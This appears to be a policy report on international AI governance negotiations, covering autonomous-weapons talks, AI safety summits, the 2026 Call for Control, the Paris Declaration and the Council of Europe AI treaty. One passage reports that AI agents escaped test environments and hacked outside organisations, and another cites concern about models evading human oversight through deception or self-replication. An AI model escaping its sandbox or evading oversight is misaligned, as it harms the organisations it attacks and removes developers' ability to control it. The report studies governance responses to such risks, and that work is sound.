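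The declaration affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged risk assessments and robust testing. Although it was not binding, Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process, said that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. This would fit the usual pattern in which stronger texts attract fewer signatures. Delegates also said that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. NATO members including Britain, Canada, France and Germany signed, but the United States did not.

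Those who want a more inclusive process have turned back to the UN. In December 2025, the General Assembly voted 167 to 5 for informal talks on military AI, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States and Russia both voted against, but Russia still attended the talks in Geneva in June 2026 and submitted a paper. The United States did not attend. China supported creating a new UN process. Kenya announced at the talks that it would host a fourth REAIM summit in April 2027, according to Just Security.

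#### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's parties meet in a review conference every five years. In 2021, they could not agree to begin negotiations on autonomous weapons. Before the November 2026 conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed launching talks on a set of rules. The United States proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument.

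Russia blocked the agenda on the first morning of the UN killer robot talks by objecting to the role of observers, who included campaign groups and the EU. No other state supported its demand that observers speak only at the end, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, but under the consensus rule Russia could block the agenda alone. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, moved the talks into closed informal consultations, as The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports. Russia had used the same objection to force an informal meeting in November 2024, according to Varella's *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (2024).

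Closing the room therefore served Russia's purposes, whether or not it also helped the others compromise. It removed an audience that criticised Russia's conduct in Ukraine and excluded the EU, so European governments had to speak through their own delegations. States outside the convention also lost access. Egypt, which has signed but not ratified it, could vote on the subject in New York but could not join the closed talks in Geneva. On the last day, its delegation shouted at the president in protest, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a summary of a *Guardian* report.

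By Friday night, delegates had moved to a smaller room because the main hall was being used for the opening ceremony of the world chess championship. Diario Libre's *Se alarga la reunión de la ONU sobre "robots asesinos"* (2026) reports that delegates spent much of a short break gathered around the Russian representative. Later, 15 of them withdrew to a staircase to talk quietly. Nobody had selected these 15 under any published procedure, and anything they worked out still needed the full membership's acceptance.

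The parties reached agreement early on Saturday. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some had objected to the word "negotiate" and that, according to Thöni, they settled on "develop" instead. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The mandate is more than the parties could agree on in 2021, and its timetable is shorter than the United States had proposed, though campaigners called it watered down.

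The huddles may have helped, but the sceptical powers also had reason to avoid a complete failure. Just Security explains that major military states prefer this convention because its consensus rule protects them. If the conference had collapsed, treaty supporters would have had a stronger case for moving to the General Assembly or negotiating among themselves, as governments did when they banned cluster munitions in 2008. The mandate keeps the subject in a forum where Russia and the United States each have a veto.

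The opponents of binding rules weren't a cohesive bloc either. Diplomats quoted in the *Guardian* report accused Russia of deliberate obstruction but said the American delegates had sought a consensus text. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, thought other governments were hiding behind Russia and said that "nobody's innocent", according to Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*. If Meyer is right, Russia was less isolated than it appeared, because governments that privately agreed with it didn't need to object themselves.

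Published accounts disagree about where France and Germany stood. IBTimes UK lists both among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules, while Antena 3 puts them among those that preferred a non-binding agreement. They may have supported a timetable in public and argued for something weaker in private, or one of the reports may be wrong. Most of the week's talks took place behind closed doors, so outsiders can't tell whether the European countries stayed united.

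### Why signatures count for less than in trade

At the Doha trade conference, the EU could satisfy several members of the Like Minded Group by granting a waiver that required only a small concession. In the published accounts of the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, Russia and the United States received softer wording, but nobody seems to have offered either of them anything beyond changes to the text. It is hard to think of an offer that would have worked. A government that expects a weapon to decide a future war will not readily exchange it for market access, and one that does may be unable to recover the capability it gave up.

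Adding signatories does not solve this problem. Suppose three powers can build a weapon, and each gains 6 if all three refrain but loses 10 if it refrains and at least one of the others does not. A power that builds the weapon gets 0 whatever the others do. Refraining is worthwhile only if the power thinks there is at least a 62.5% chance that both of the others will refrain too. If it thinks each has an independent 75% chance of refraining, the chance that both will is only about 56%, so it builds. The signatures of 160 countries that could not have built the weapon do not change this calculation, unless those countries can put pressure on the three or withhold something they need.

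The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" over military AI. The three powers in this example are in a stag hunt instead, because each would refrain from building the weapon if it were sure the others would too. Reliable inspections could be enough to solve a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma an agreement would also need a penalty large enough to make building the weapon unattractive.

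Some technologies are much easier to inspect than others. In Iran, inspectors could count centrifuges and measure stocks of enriched uranium. But a drone that needs a human operator's approval to fire may look identical to one that does not, and a software update could remove the approval requirement after the inspectors have left.

Private talks can achieve less without outside verification. Moniz and Salehi could settle sensitive technical questions between themselves partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency would later check Iran's compliance and report to the governments that had not taken part. No agency has that role for autonomous weapons, so if two powers privately agreed to limit them, other states would have to take their word for it.

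## What have large and small AI meetings produced?

Governments discussing AI safety have mostly avoided the question of what each of them may build, which divided the weapons talks. Apart from a Council of Europe treaty, their joint texts since 2023 have been voluntary declarations that a government can sign without changing any law. The wording of each declaration still shows how much a particular group of states was willing to agree to.

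| Meeting or text | Participants and format | Signatories | Absent powers | Most specific safety commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 1 November 2023 | Summit of invited governments, companies and researchers | 28 countries and the EU | None | National policies will include evaluation metrics and testing tools |
| Bletchley Park, 2 November 2023 | Smaller session of governments and AI companies | None; ten countries, the EU and the companies backed a chair's statement | China | Governments will help to test new models before and after release |
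| Seoul, 21 May 2024 | Leaders' meeting by video | Ten countries and the EU | China | National AI safety institutes will work together |
| Seoul, 22 May 2024 | Ministers' meeting | 27 countries and the EU | China attended but did not sign | Countries agree on some capabilities that could pose severe risks |
| Paris, February 2025 | Summit of governments, companies and campaigners | More than 60 | United States, Britain | Work on AI transparency will continue |
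| New Delhi, February 2026 | Summit attended by tens of thousands | 86 countries and two international organisations | None | Voluntary initiatives, for example on research |
| Geneva, 6–7 July 2026 | UN Global Dialogue: plenaries and open breakout sessions | None; the co-chairs wrote a summary | The United States sent a working-level official | None |
| Call for Control, 21 September 2026 | Joint appeal, open for endorsement | 20 countries and the president of the European Commission | United States, China, Britain, France | Companies should accept mandatory testing before release |
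| UN Security Council, 23 September 2026 | Council members with invited experts and executives | None | None | None |
| Paris Declaration, 9 November 2026 | Joint declaration by governments and companies | Nine governments and nine companies | United States, China | Developers will be able to shut down models, including during training |

Officials sometimes write a text before the meeting where leaders announce it. Britain published the Bletchley Declaration on the summit's opening morning, so diplomats must have settled it earlier, probably by consulting governments one at a time. If other hosts worked the same way, we can learn little from the declarations of large summits about what a plenary debate can produce.

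### More signatures, weaker wording

Both the United States and China supported the Bletchley Declaration. The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that the countries attending agreed to it on the first day. They accepted that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, and pledged to include evaluation metrics and tools for safety testing in their national policies. Computer Weekly noted that they also allowed for national approaches to differ.

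The hosts of the Paris summit in February 2025 broadened the subject from safety to inclusive and sustainable AI. The signatories promised in general terms to keep addressing risks to information integrity and to continue work on transparency, according to the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada. China signed, but the United States and Britain did not, for nearly opposite reasons. The American government warned that regulation could hold back innovation. A British spokesperson, quoted in HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal with harder questions about national security. Governments that decline to sign therefore don't always want weaker wording.

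The United States was again a signatory when it signed the New Delhi statement of February 2026. China signed too, according to The Brussels Times. The signatories recognised the importance of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation, as Free Malaysia Today reported. They also agreed that it was important to understand the potential security aspects better. At the same summit, Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, so he evidently did not regard the statement as a form of it.

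Two critics of the AI industry disagreed about the statement's value. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, called the commitments "not completely inconsequential". He thought the most important thing was that governments had made any commitments at all, because they could later develop them into binding law. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, saw "another round of generic voluntary promises". Kak considered the wide support a bad sign, reasoning that if even the United States could sign after refusing in Paris, the industry must approve of the agenda.

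Russell's hope depends on whether later agreements build on the statement, and the evidence so far favours Kak. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) lists earlier work that it builds on, including the G7's Hiroshima process, the September Call and the commitments that companies made in Seoul, but not the New Delhi statement. That statement may still have influenced governments in ways that a preamble would not show, and nine months is a short time to develop binding law.

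The wording on safety probably weakened partly because the subject of the meetings changed, and not only because the number of signatories grew. The hosts called the meetings a "Safety Summit" at Bletchley, an "Action Summit" in Paris and an "Impact Summit" in New Delhi. Many of the governments that joined along the way had more urgent concerns than the behaviour of frontier models, the most capable AI systems.

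### How the UN Global Dialogue was organised

UN documents show that the thematic sessions in Geneva, including the one on safety, were breakouts, although Tanner and colleagues describe a plenary on each of four themes. In its *Draft Note on themes and structure of the Global Dialogue*, the United Nations planned a breakout format with up to two parallel discussions, and it repeated this description on its page for the safety session. The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the safety and human rights sessions at the same hour on the second day, so they cannot both have been plenaries.

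However, these breakouts differed from small groups like the WTO's Green Room because nobody selected a few states to attend or drafted a text. In the safety session, two co-chairs, one from Costa Rica and one from the non-profit Partnership on AI, opened a discussion among panellists, who had three minutes for each answer. Governments and other participants were due to speak afterwards from a list. The four themes shared two time slots, so a delegate attending alone could follow only two of them and had to choose between the sessions on safety and human rights.

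In the safety session, the Costa Rican co-chair proposed that countries work on shared terms, comparable risk categories, compatible incident reporting and multilingual evaluation methods before the 2027 Dialogue, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. The co-chairs of the whole Dialogue later observed four areas of emerging convergence, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*: AI's promise and its wider implications, gaps in countries' capacity, the protection of human rights and children, and the need for cooperation. None of the four is specifically about testing or incident reporting.

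This result may have reflected what governments wanted more than the meeting's format. Tanner and colleagues report that the consultations before the meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A better-designed meeting of the same governments would probably have emphasised capacity-building too.

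Before the Dialogue, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) warned against two days of scripted national statements, which they expected to repeat well-known positions. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, their paper for New York University's Center on International Cooperation, recommended discussing a few questions on each theme, with short contributions and a moderator who would look for agreement and disagreement. They argued that delegates could speak candidly because nobody was negotiating.

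The organisers followed some of this advice in the breakouts, but kept the national statements. The draft programme set aside two and a half hours for them on the first day, enough for 50 speakers at three minutes each. But the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* counts 163 delegations (earlier reports said nearer 170). The transcript of the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* shows ministers still working through the first day's list of speakers on the second afternoon.

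Camelli and de Mooij may have been too hopeful about candour, because delegates had no text to defend but still had an audience. The meeting drew more than 3,000 participants, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, and the UN put recordings online. Scripted statements also have some value for small states, which can use them to put a position on record without having to out-argue a larger delegation. At a later discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, more than one participant saw the Geneva meeting as the first real opportunity for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance, while others found the debate abstract.

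### The smaller sessions at Bletchley and Seoul

On the second day at Bletchley, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met a smaller group of governments and AI companies. They agreed that governments should take part in testing new models for risks to national security and society. China had endorsed the declaration the day before but was not in this group. The smaller group went further than the full summit, but it differed in both size and membership, so the comparison cannot show which mattered.

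Seoul is a better comparison because the United States signed both the smaller and the larger group's texts, and China signed neither. On 21 May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU issued a declaration. They also signed a statement of intent on AI safety science, under which their publicly funded institutes would coordinate technical work, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI*. These were the same ten countries that had joined Sunak's session at Bletchley. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a separate statement.

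The larger group wrote the more detailed account of the dangers. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* quotes the ministers' agreement that severe risks could arise if a model meaningfully helped non-state actors to obtain chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for example through deception or by replicating without permission. The ministers were less definite about what to do. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* quotes a list of criteria that risk assessments "may include" and notes that their statement lacked specificity.

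The smaller group's statement of intent led to a working organisation. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) announced in its mission statement that institutes and offices from nine countries and the European Commission had launched it in San Francisco that November. Kenya joined at the launch although it had not been one of the ten. The members have since renamed the network, and the 2026 Paris Declaration cites it as a way to make evaluation results easier to compare.

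This suggests that a small group can be useful for organising joint work, even when a larger group can agree on equally strong language. But several of the ten already had safety institutes or were setting them up, so they had something to coordinate. The 27 might have founded the same network if they had all had institutes.

China's decision not to sign in Seoul is hard to interpret. Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation on AI safety* suggests that China may have been reluctant to join arrangements it considered Western-centric. Yet the Chinese company Zhipu was among 16 developers that separately promised in Seoul to publish thresholds for intolerable risk and not to deploy models that exceeded them. According to Brookings, Beijing probably approved Zhipu's participation as a trial.

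The ten promised to include a wide range of stakeholders in discussions of AI governance, according to Digital Watch's *Seoul declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI*. But they did not send their text to the ministers for approval. The small sessions at Bletchley and Seoul were therefore closer to minilateralism than to the drafting groups in climate talks, even though they were held at larger events.

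Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) recommended a different use of small groups in *International AI safety dialogues*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, published the day before Bletchley opened. They advised organisers to sometimes split participants into working groups, particularly when the main group is deadlocked. They argued that people find it easier to have a meaningful discussion in a small group, and that organisers can choose participants who have the right expertise or are likely to get on. One of their examples, from unofficial talks between India and Pakistan, is a working group of submariners, whose shared experience could help them trust each other.

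In this model, the working group looks for a position that everyone in the main meeting can share. The small sessions at Bletchley and Seoul did not have that job, and at Bletchley the full summit had already agreed on its declaration. Guest and colleagues also based their advice on a narrow set of sources: earlier scientific conferences, handbooks for unofficial diplomacy and their own judgement. They wrote mainly for researchers who meet unofficially, and warned that some of their recommendations might not suit talks between governments.

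### The Call, the Security Council and the Paris Declaration

By the autumn of 2026, governments had more reason to worry about control of AI. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI software. Anthropic and Meta reported that their models had also hacked other organisations during testing, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

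Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, responded on 21 September by launching *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries supported it, as did Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. The countries were fairly diverse, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and Turkey, but neither of the two leading AI powers took part.

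Two days later, the Security Council held a high-level meeting on AI. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted rapid reporting systems and common standards for measuring risks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also suggested a notification system for incidents that affect global security. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, called for companies to share full records of what their agents had done. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports these proposals but no decision by the Council.

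Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone signed the Paris Declaration on 9 November. Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI. Some leading American developers therefore accepted commitments that the US government had not, although Google and Meta did not sign.

| Subject | Bletchley, 2023 | New Delhi, 2026 | September 2026 Call | November 2026 Paris Declaration |
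|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | National policies will include evaluation metrics and testing tools | Signatories recognise voluntary measures led by industry | Companies should accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access | Signatories will create a common framework and publish non-sensitive findings; developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate" |
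| Incident reporting | No commitment | No commitment reported | Governments should share reports of serious safety incidents | Signatories see value in classifying incidents in the same way and in exploring a cooperation mechanism |
| Loss of control | Signatories recognise the risk of unintended problems of control | No commitment reported | AI must stay under human control; UN members should explore an institution that convenes states when models cross capability thresholds | The common framework will cover loss of control; developers will be able to shut down models, including during training and internal use |

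The Call has the strongest wording on evaluation, since its signatories want testing to be mandatory. But they addressed this demand to companies that had not signed, and did not promise laws to enforce it. In Paris, the companies themselves promised to support independent evaluation, but only where it is appropriate, proportionate to the risk and consistent with existing arrangements. A developer could probably meet all three conditions by continuing what it already does. The promise to publish findings in a standard format and create a public repository for them is more concrete than anything on evaluation in the Call.

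The Paris wording on incident reporting is clearly weaker. The signatories say they are committed to reporting and early warning, but agree only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. This is less than Altman and Amodei had requested at the Security Council seven weeks earlier, although both their companies signed. Another signatory may have resisted, or the 18 parties may have been unable to settle the details.

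The results are most comparable on loss of control. The institution proposed in the Call could do more than any single company, but it does not exist, and nobody has defined the thresholds that would trigger its meetings. A shutdown mechanism is a smaller step that a developer can take immediately, but the Paris signatories set no deadline for it and left oversight to national authorities.

Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both texts. They called for mandatory testing in September but accepted testing with qualifications in November. They may have seen the November text as a first step towards the demands in the Call, which it mentions approvingly. Even so, the difference suggests that governments have to settle for softer language when the companies that must carry out a commitment also sign it. In return, governments get promises from the organisations that control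 the models.

Neither text satisfied everyone who wanted stronger rules. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the Call did not create an agency or a compulsory testing system. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German civil rights organisation, objected that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He argued in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that the EU and the United States could act sooner by enforcing existing laws and holding developers liable.

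### Did small groups write stronger texts because they were small?

The Paris statement of February 2025 lacked strong wording on safety, although the United States did not join it and more than 60 others were free to write it without American consent. American absence was therefore not enough to produce strong wording. Nor did American participation always prevent specific commitments, since the United States helped to found the network of safety institutes in 2024. American policy changed after a new administration took office in January 2025, so a state that was enthusiastic at one meeting could be reluctant at the next.

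| | United States signed | United States did not sign |
|---|---|---|
| More than 60 signatories | New Delhi, 2026: voluntary measures | Paris, February 2025: general promises |
| Fewer than 30 signatories | Bletchley, 2023, and Seoul, 2024: testing and safety institutes | The Call and the Paris Declaration, 2026: testing, incidents and loss of control |

The table seems to favour small groups, with or without the United States, but it includes only groups that met or signed because they were interested in safety. Other small or selective groups did not write similar texts. Tanner and colleagues report that G7 leaders discussed sharing information about AI incidents at Évian in June 2026, but that their final texts left out the Hiroshima process, the G7's own framework for advanced AI. The texts were more specific about children, calling for systems suited to users' ages and coordinated action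 against AI-generated abuse material. The same governments, in the same format, could therefore agree on details when they wanted similar things.

That month, the United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement at the summit of Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain initiative. In the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan), they said they wanted an approach to AI that promotes entrepreneurship and innovation. Selecting the participants made it easier to reach a common position, but that position was about growth. The Security Council has only 15 members, including both leading AI powers. It adopted nothing, though its public meeting may never have been meant to produce a text.

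The Call's wording alone does not easily explain China's absence. The chair's statement at China's own AI conference in July called for AI to remain under human control and for leading companies to develop it prudently (Jiemian, *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*, 2026). The leaders behind the Call wanted much the same. China may have objected to the proposed verification, or preferred not to endorse an initiative led by others while it was building its own World AI Cooperation Organization.

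The small number of signatories may be a result of the Call's strong text rather than its cause. This would be so if Stubb and Støre wrote the text before looking for support. The Call remains open for endorsement, and many new signatories would weaken this explanation, unless someone softened the text to attract them.

Timing also complicates the comparison, because the two texts that cover loss of control most fully came after the hacking incidents of July 2026, and the New Delhi summit was held before them. Delegates at a large summit in October might also have written something stronger than the February statement.

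The membership of these groups therefore explains what they produced better than their format does. Governments and companies wrote specific safety commitments when they already wanted them, and small groups made it easier to leave out those who did not. The network that grew out of Seoul is the best evidence that a small group can also help willing states organise joint work. Organisers could learn more by asking the same governments to comment on one draft in open session and then in a closed one, and publishing both versions. They could do this in 2027, at the second UN Dialogue in May or the next AI summit in Geneva.

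## How did closed drafting shape the first AI treaty?

Negotiators in Strasbourg moved the text of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first binding international treaty on AI, back and forth between open and closed meetings from 2022 to 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU and from the Council in which EU ministers make laws. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, reconstructed the talks partly from seven interviews, mostly with participants.

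The treaty is only partly about AI safety as the summits have discussed it. It requires states to make sure that AI is compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, for example by assessing risks and letting people challenge decisions that affect them. The treaty covers a dangerous frontier model only if it threatens one of those three. The governments in Strasbourg were writing legal obligations, so they had more reason than the summit delegations to argue about each clause.

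### An open plenary and a closed drafting group

The Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which negotiated the treaty, met in plenary with a large audience. The International Chamber of Commerce's *Second Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists the 46 member states, six observer states including the United States, Canada and Japan, and representatives of the EU, other international organisations, companies and campaign groups. The drafting group, by contrast, admitted only potential parties to the treaty.

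Every state in the talks could therefore attend the drafting group, which made it more like a heads-of-delegation meeting in the climate talks than a Green Room meeting at the WTO. The case is better evidence about the effects of excluding observers than about the effects of limiting the number of governments.

The committee created the group in September 2022. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) on that session, some delegations wanted a smaller format and preferred to publish a description of the draft only after they had agreed on its main elements. The business observers' account, ICC's *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), says that the United States proposed the group with support from Canada and Britain, but that the committee never formally approved it by consensus. The minutes nevertheless presented it as approved.

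In January 2023, six observer organisations, including AlgorithmWatch and Fair Trials, asked to join the drafting group or at least to watch it in silence. Four member states sympathised, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) on the January session. ICC reports that Slovenia and Austria were among the delegations that supported outside expertise, and that the other countries agreed to keep the group closed after Britain and the EU recommended it.

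Published accounts give two reasons for the closure. Statewatch, a civil liberties organisation, quoted a report by the news site Euractiv that the United States had requested it "to avoid countries' positions becoming public". Officials told Hoxtell that they wanted to work faster and speak more candidly, because earlier positions had leaked. The two reasons are compatible, since a delegation that wants to speak candidly has reason to keep its positions secret. However, Statewatch had already obtained and published the first draft and several governments' comments on it.

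The committee's chair, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, offered the observers a compromise. A plenary would take place before and after every drafting meeting. Observers would receive the new text within a few days, with the reasons for each change, and could propose their own wording. The arrangement resembled the French approach in Paris, where absent states saw new drafts while they could still influence them.

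The arrangement worked less well than Schneider had described. Drafting documents were confidential, so observers could not show them to their own members before commenting, and Hoxtell reports that they also had little time to comment. They often repeated their written points aloud in plenary to make sure governments had noticed them. For the December 2023 meeting, the Council of Europe (2023) scheduled two days of drafting immediately before two days of plenary, which left observers no working day in between to study the changes.

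### Should the treaty bind private companies?

The first draft covered companies as well as governments. At a plenary in September 2022 that observers attended, some delegations objected and argued for focusing on public authorities. Observers had therefore heard the main dispute before the drafting group met.

The chair's next version, the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft* (2023), still covered activities involving AI systems "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". The United States said it could accept binding rules only on governments and on companies acting for them. Hoxtell's explanation is that Congress had not decided how to regulate AI and President Biden's executive order applied largely to federal agencies. Canada, Japan and Britain supported the American position.

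The EU wanted the treaty to cover companies by default and let governments opt out, while the United States wanted it to exclude companies unless a government opted in. Governments could have exempted their companies under either rule, but the EU's rule would have required them to announce that they were exempting companies from a human rights treaty. Hoxtell notes that the American version avoided this embarrassment. The choice of default mattered partly because of how the public might react, even though the negotiators debated it in private.

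The United States had proposed opt-in wording by June 2023, which reached the press within about a week. In July, the chair circulated the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Its article on scope no longer mentioned public or private actors. It referred to any AI system that could interfere with human rights, so companies were arguably still covered. The chair had proposed this article and the committee had not yet discussed it, so the new wording only postponed the dispute.

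By December, the negotiators had produced three alternatives, which appear side by side in the Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023):

| Option | Government use of AI | Use by private companies |
|---|---|---|
| A | Covered | Covered by the same general wording |
| B | Covered, including companies acting for a government | Each state undertakes to take "appropriate steps" |
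| C | Covered; states must take "all appropriate measures", including laws | Covered, but states may address the risks "progressively" |

The draft did not name the states behind each option. Outsiders could see that governments disagreed, but they had to rely on leaks and interviews to find out who wanted what.

In January 2024, the talks reached a stalemate. The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to companies, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). Of these five, only Britain was a voting member of the Council of Europe. The others had influence because they could stay out of the treaty, which would make it much less useful to everyone else.

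Negotiators finished the text in March. Under the final clause, each party must apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. It must also address risks from other private companies, and declare whether it will do so by applying the treaty's obligations to them or through other appropriate measures. The clause is close to option B with a declaration added. Hoxtell credits the European Commission with securing the declaration.

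The declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* show how governments have used this choice. Norway will apply the treaty's obligations to private actors, as will the EU through its AI Act, which regulates AI companies directly. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures. Hoxtell describes the clause as an exemption for most private-sector activity, which is a slight overstatement because even Ukraine has to address the risks. But a government wanting to do very little could probably defend almost any policy as "appropriate".

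The United States also argued, unsuccessfully, that the treaty should cover AI used for national security, partly so that governments that abuse human rights could not join while exempting their security services. The EU refused because its members regard national security as their own responsibility and had not authorised the Commission to negotiate about it. The final treaty exempts these uses, on the understanding that they comply with international law.

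Hoxtell's account suggests that the exemption for security and the weaker rule for companies came from limits on what the negotiators could agree to, rather than from the kind of trade that closed rooms are supposed to encourage. American negotiators lacked the domestic authority to accept binding rules for companies, and the Commission lacked a mandate on national security, so neither had a concession to trade. On each question, the result was close to what the least willing major participant would accept, as Underdal's law predicts.

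### How the European Union kept one position

The EU's 27 members made up more than half of the Council of Europe's membership, and the European Commission negotiated for all of them. The Commission was not ready when the talks began, because EU institutions were still arguing about the AI Act and it did not want a treaty that conflicted with the act. At the September 2022 meeting, the EU announced that neither the Commission nor any member state could take an official position on the draft until the Commission had a negotiating mandate, so they could only ask questions.

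CADE's *Civil society organisations urge EU not to delay development* describes a statement in which eight campaign groups criticised the EU's conduct. Hoxtell's interviewees confirm that Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks. The member states approved the mandate in November 2022, and serious negotiation began in spring 2023.

The European Commission explains that the mandate rested on a rule that lets the EU negotiate treaties likely to affect its common laws. The Commission also relied on the duty of "sincere cooperation", a principle of EU law that requires member states to help the Union carry out its tasks. The main causes of the bloc's unity were therefore in place before the drafting group began work on the substance. A bloc without this kind of legal structure, such as the Group of 77, could not expect closed drafting to produce the same discipline.

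EU governments disagreed over whether to close the drafting sessions to observers. Slovenia and Austria appeared sympathetic to the observers. Hoxtell reports that the Commission also favoured open drafting at first, but gave in after some member states sided with Britain and the United States. So when ICC heard the EU defend the closed group in January 2023, the Commission was defending a compromise among member states.

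Closed drafting probably made it easier for the EU to accept a weaker rule on companies. Germany, France, Spain and at least five other members cared more about attracting many countries than about writing an ambitious text, and the Commission broadly agreed even while it resisted the American proposal. The closed drafting group let these governments leave the public argument to the Commission, whereas in front of campaigners they would have had to explain why an American signature was worth the weaker rule.

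The concession also changed little for companies operating in the EU, which would have to obey the AI Act whatever the treaty required. European governments were giving up only rules for other countries' companies, and they might well have done the same in open negotiations. The published accounts do not describe any attempt by the United States to win over EU members with separate offers, so the talks did not severely test the bloc's cohesion.

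### Did secrecy weaken the treaty?

Many critics thought the closed drafting and the weak clause were connected. Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* noted that civil society groups had attended every meeting of the expert committee that did the preparatory work for the treaty between 2019 and 2021. CAIDP, a research and campaign organisation, objected in *The CoE Convention on AI* that states outside the Council of Europe could sit in the drafting group and influence how the talks were run, while the Council's own long-standing observers could not. A coalition letter described in ARTICLE 19's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* called for equal treatment of the public and private sectors and no blanket exemption for national security.

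The earlier committee belonged to the same organisation and worked on the same subject with observers in the room, but it is an imperfect comparison because it was writing advice, which no government had to ratify. A delegation that disliked an idea could let it through and wait for the treaty negotiation.

Secrecy alone is also a poor explanation for why American policy survived, because delegations had argued for a focus on the public sector in an open plenary and interest groups in Washington knew what was at stake. SIIA (2024), an association of software and information companies, urged Secretary of State Antony Blinken to keep binding standards for private industry out of the treaty. Members of Congress pushed in the other direction in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. The letter cited the administration's own statement that voluntary commitments by AI companies were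 "only a first step", as well as a news story about the exclusion of campaign groups.

More publicity might have had a greater effect on Britain, Canada and Japan than on the United States. Hoxtell describes legal obstacles to a stronger American position but none for the other three, which may have had more freedom to change position. In closed sessions, they could support the United States without defending the policy to observers from their own countries. No published record shows whether publicity would have changed any of their positions.

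Observers kept some influence from outside the drafting group. Hoxtell credits them with the requirement that states assess AI's impact on human rights and the wording that ties security uses of AI to international law. Companies attended fewer plenaries after July 2023, apparently because they no longer expected the treaty to cause them much trouble.

Defenders of the compromise argue that a stricter treaty would have lost the United States and probably several of its allies. CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* noted that the treaty would have less power and reach without the American, Canadian and Japanese signatures. In 2024, the compromise looked worthwhile. The United States, Britain and Israel signed on the first day, 5 September, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. All five had threatened to stay out.

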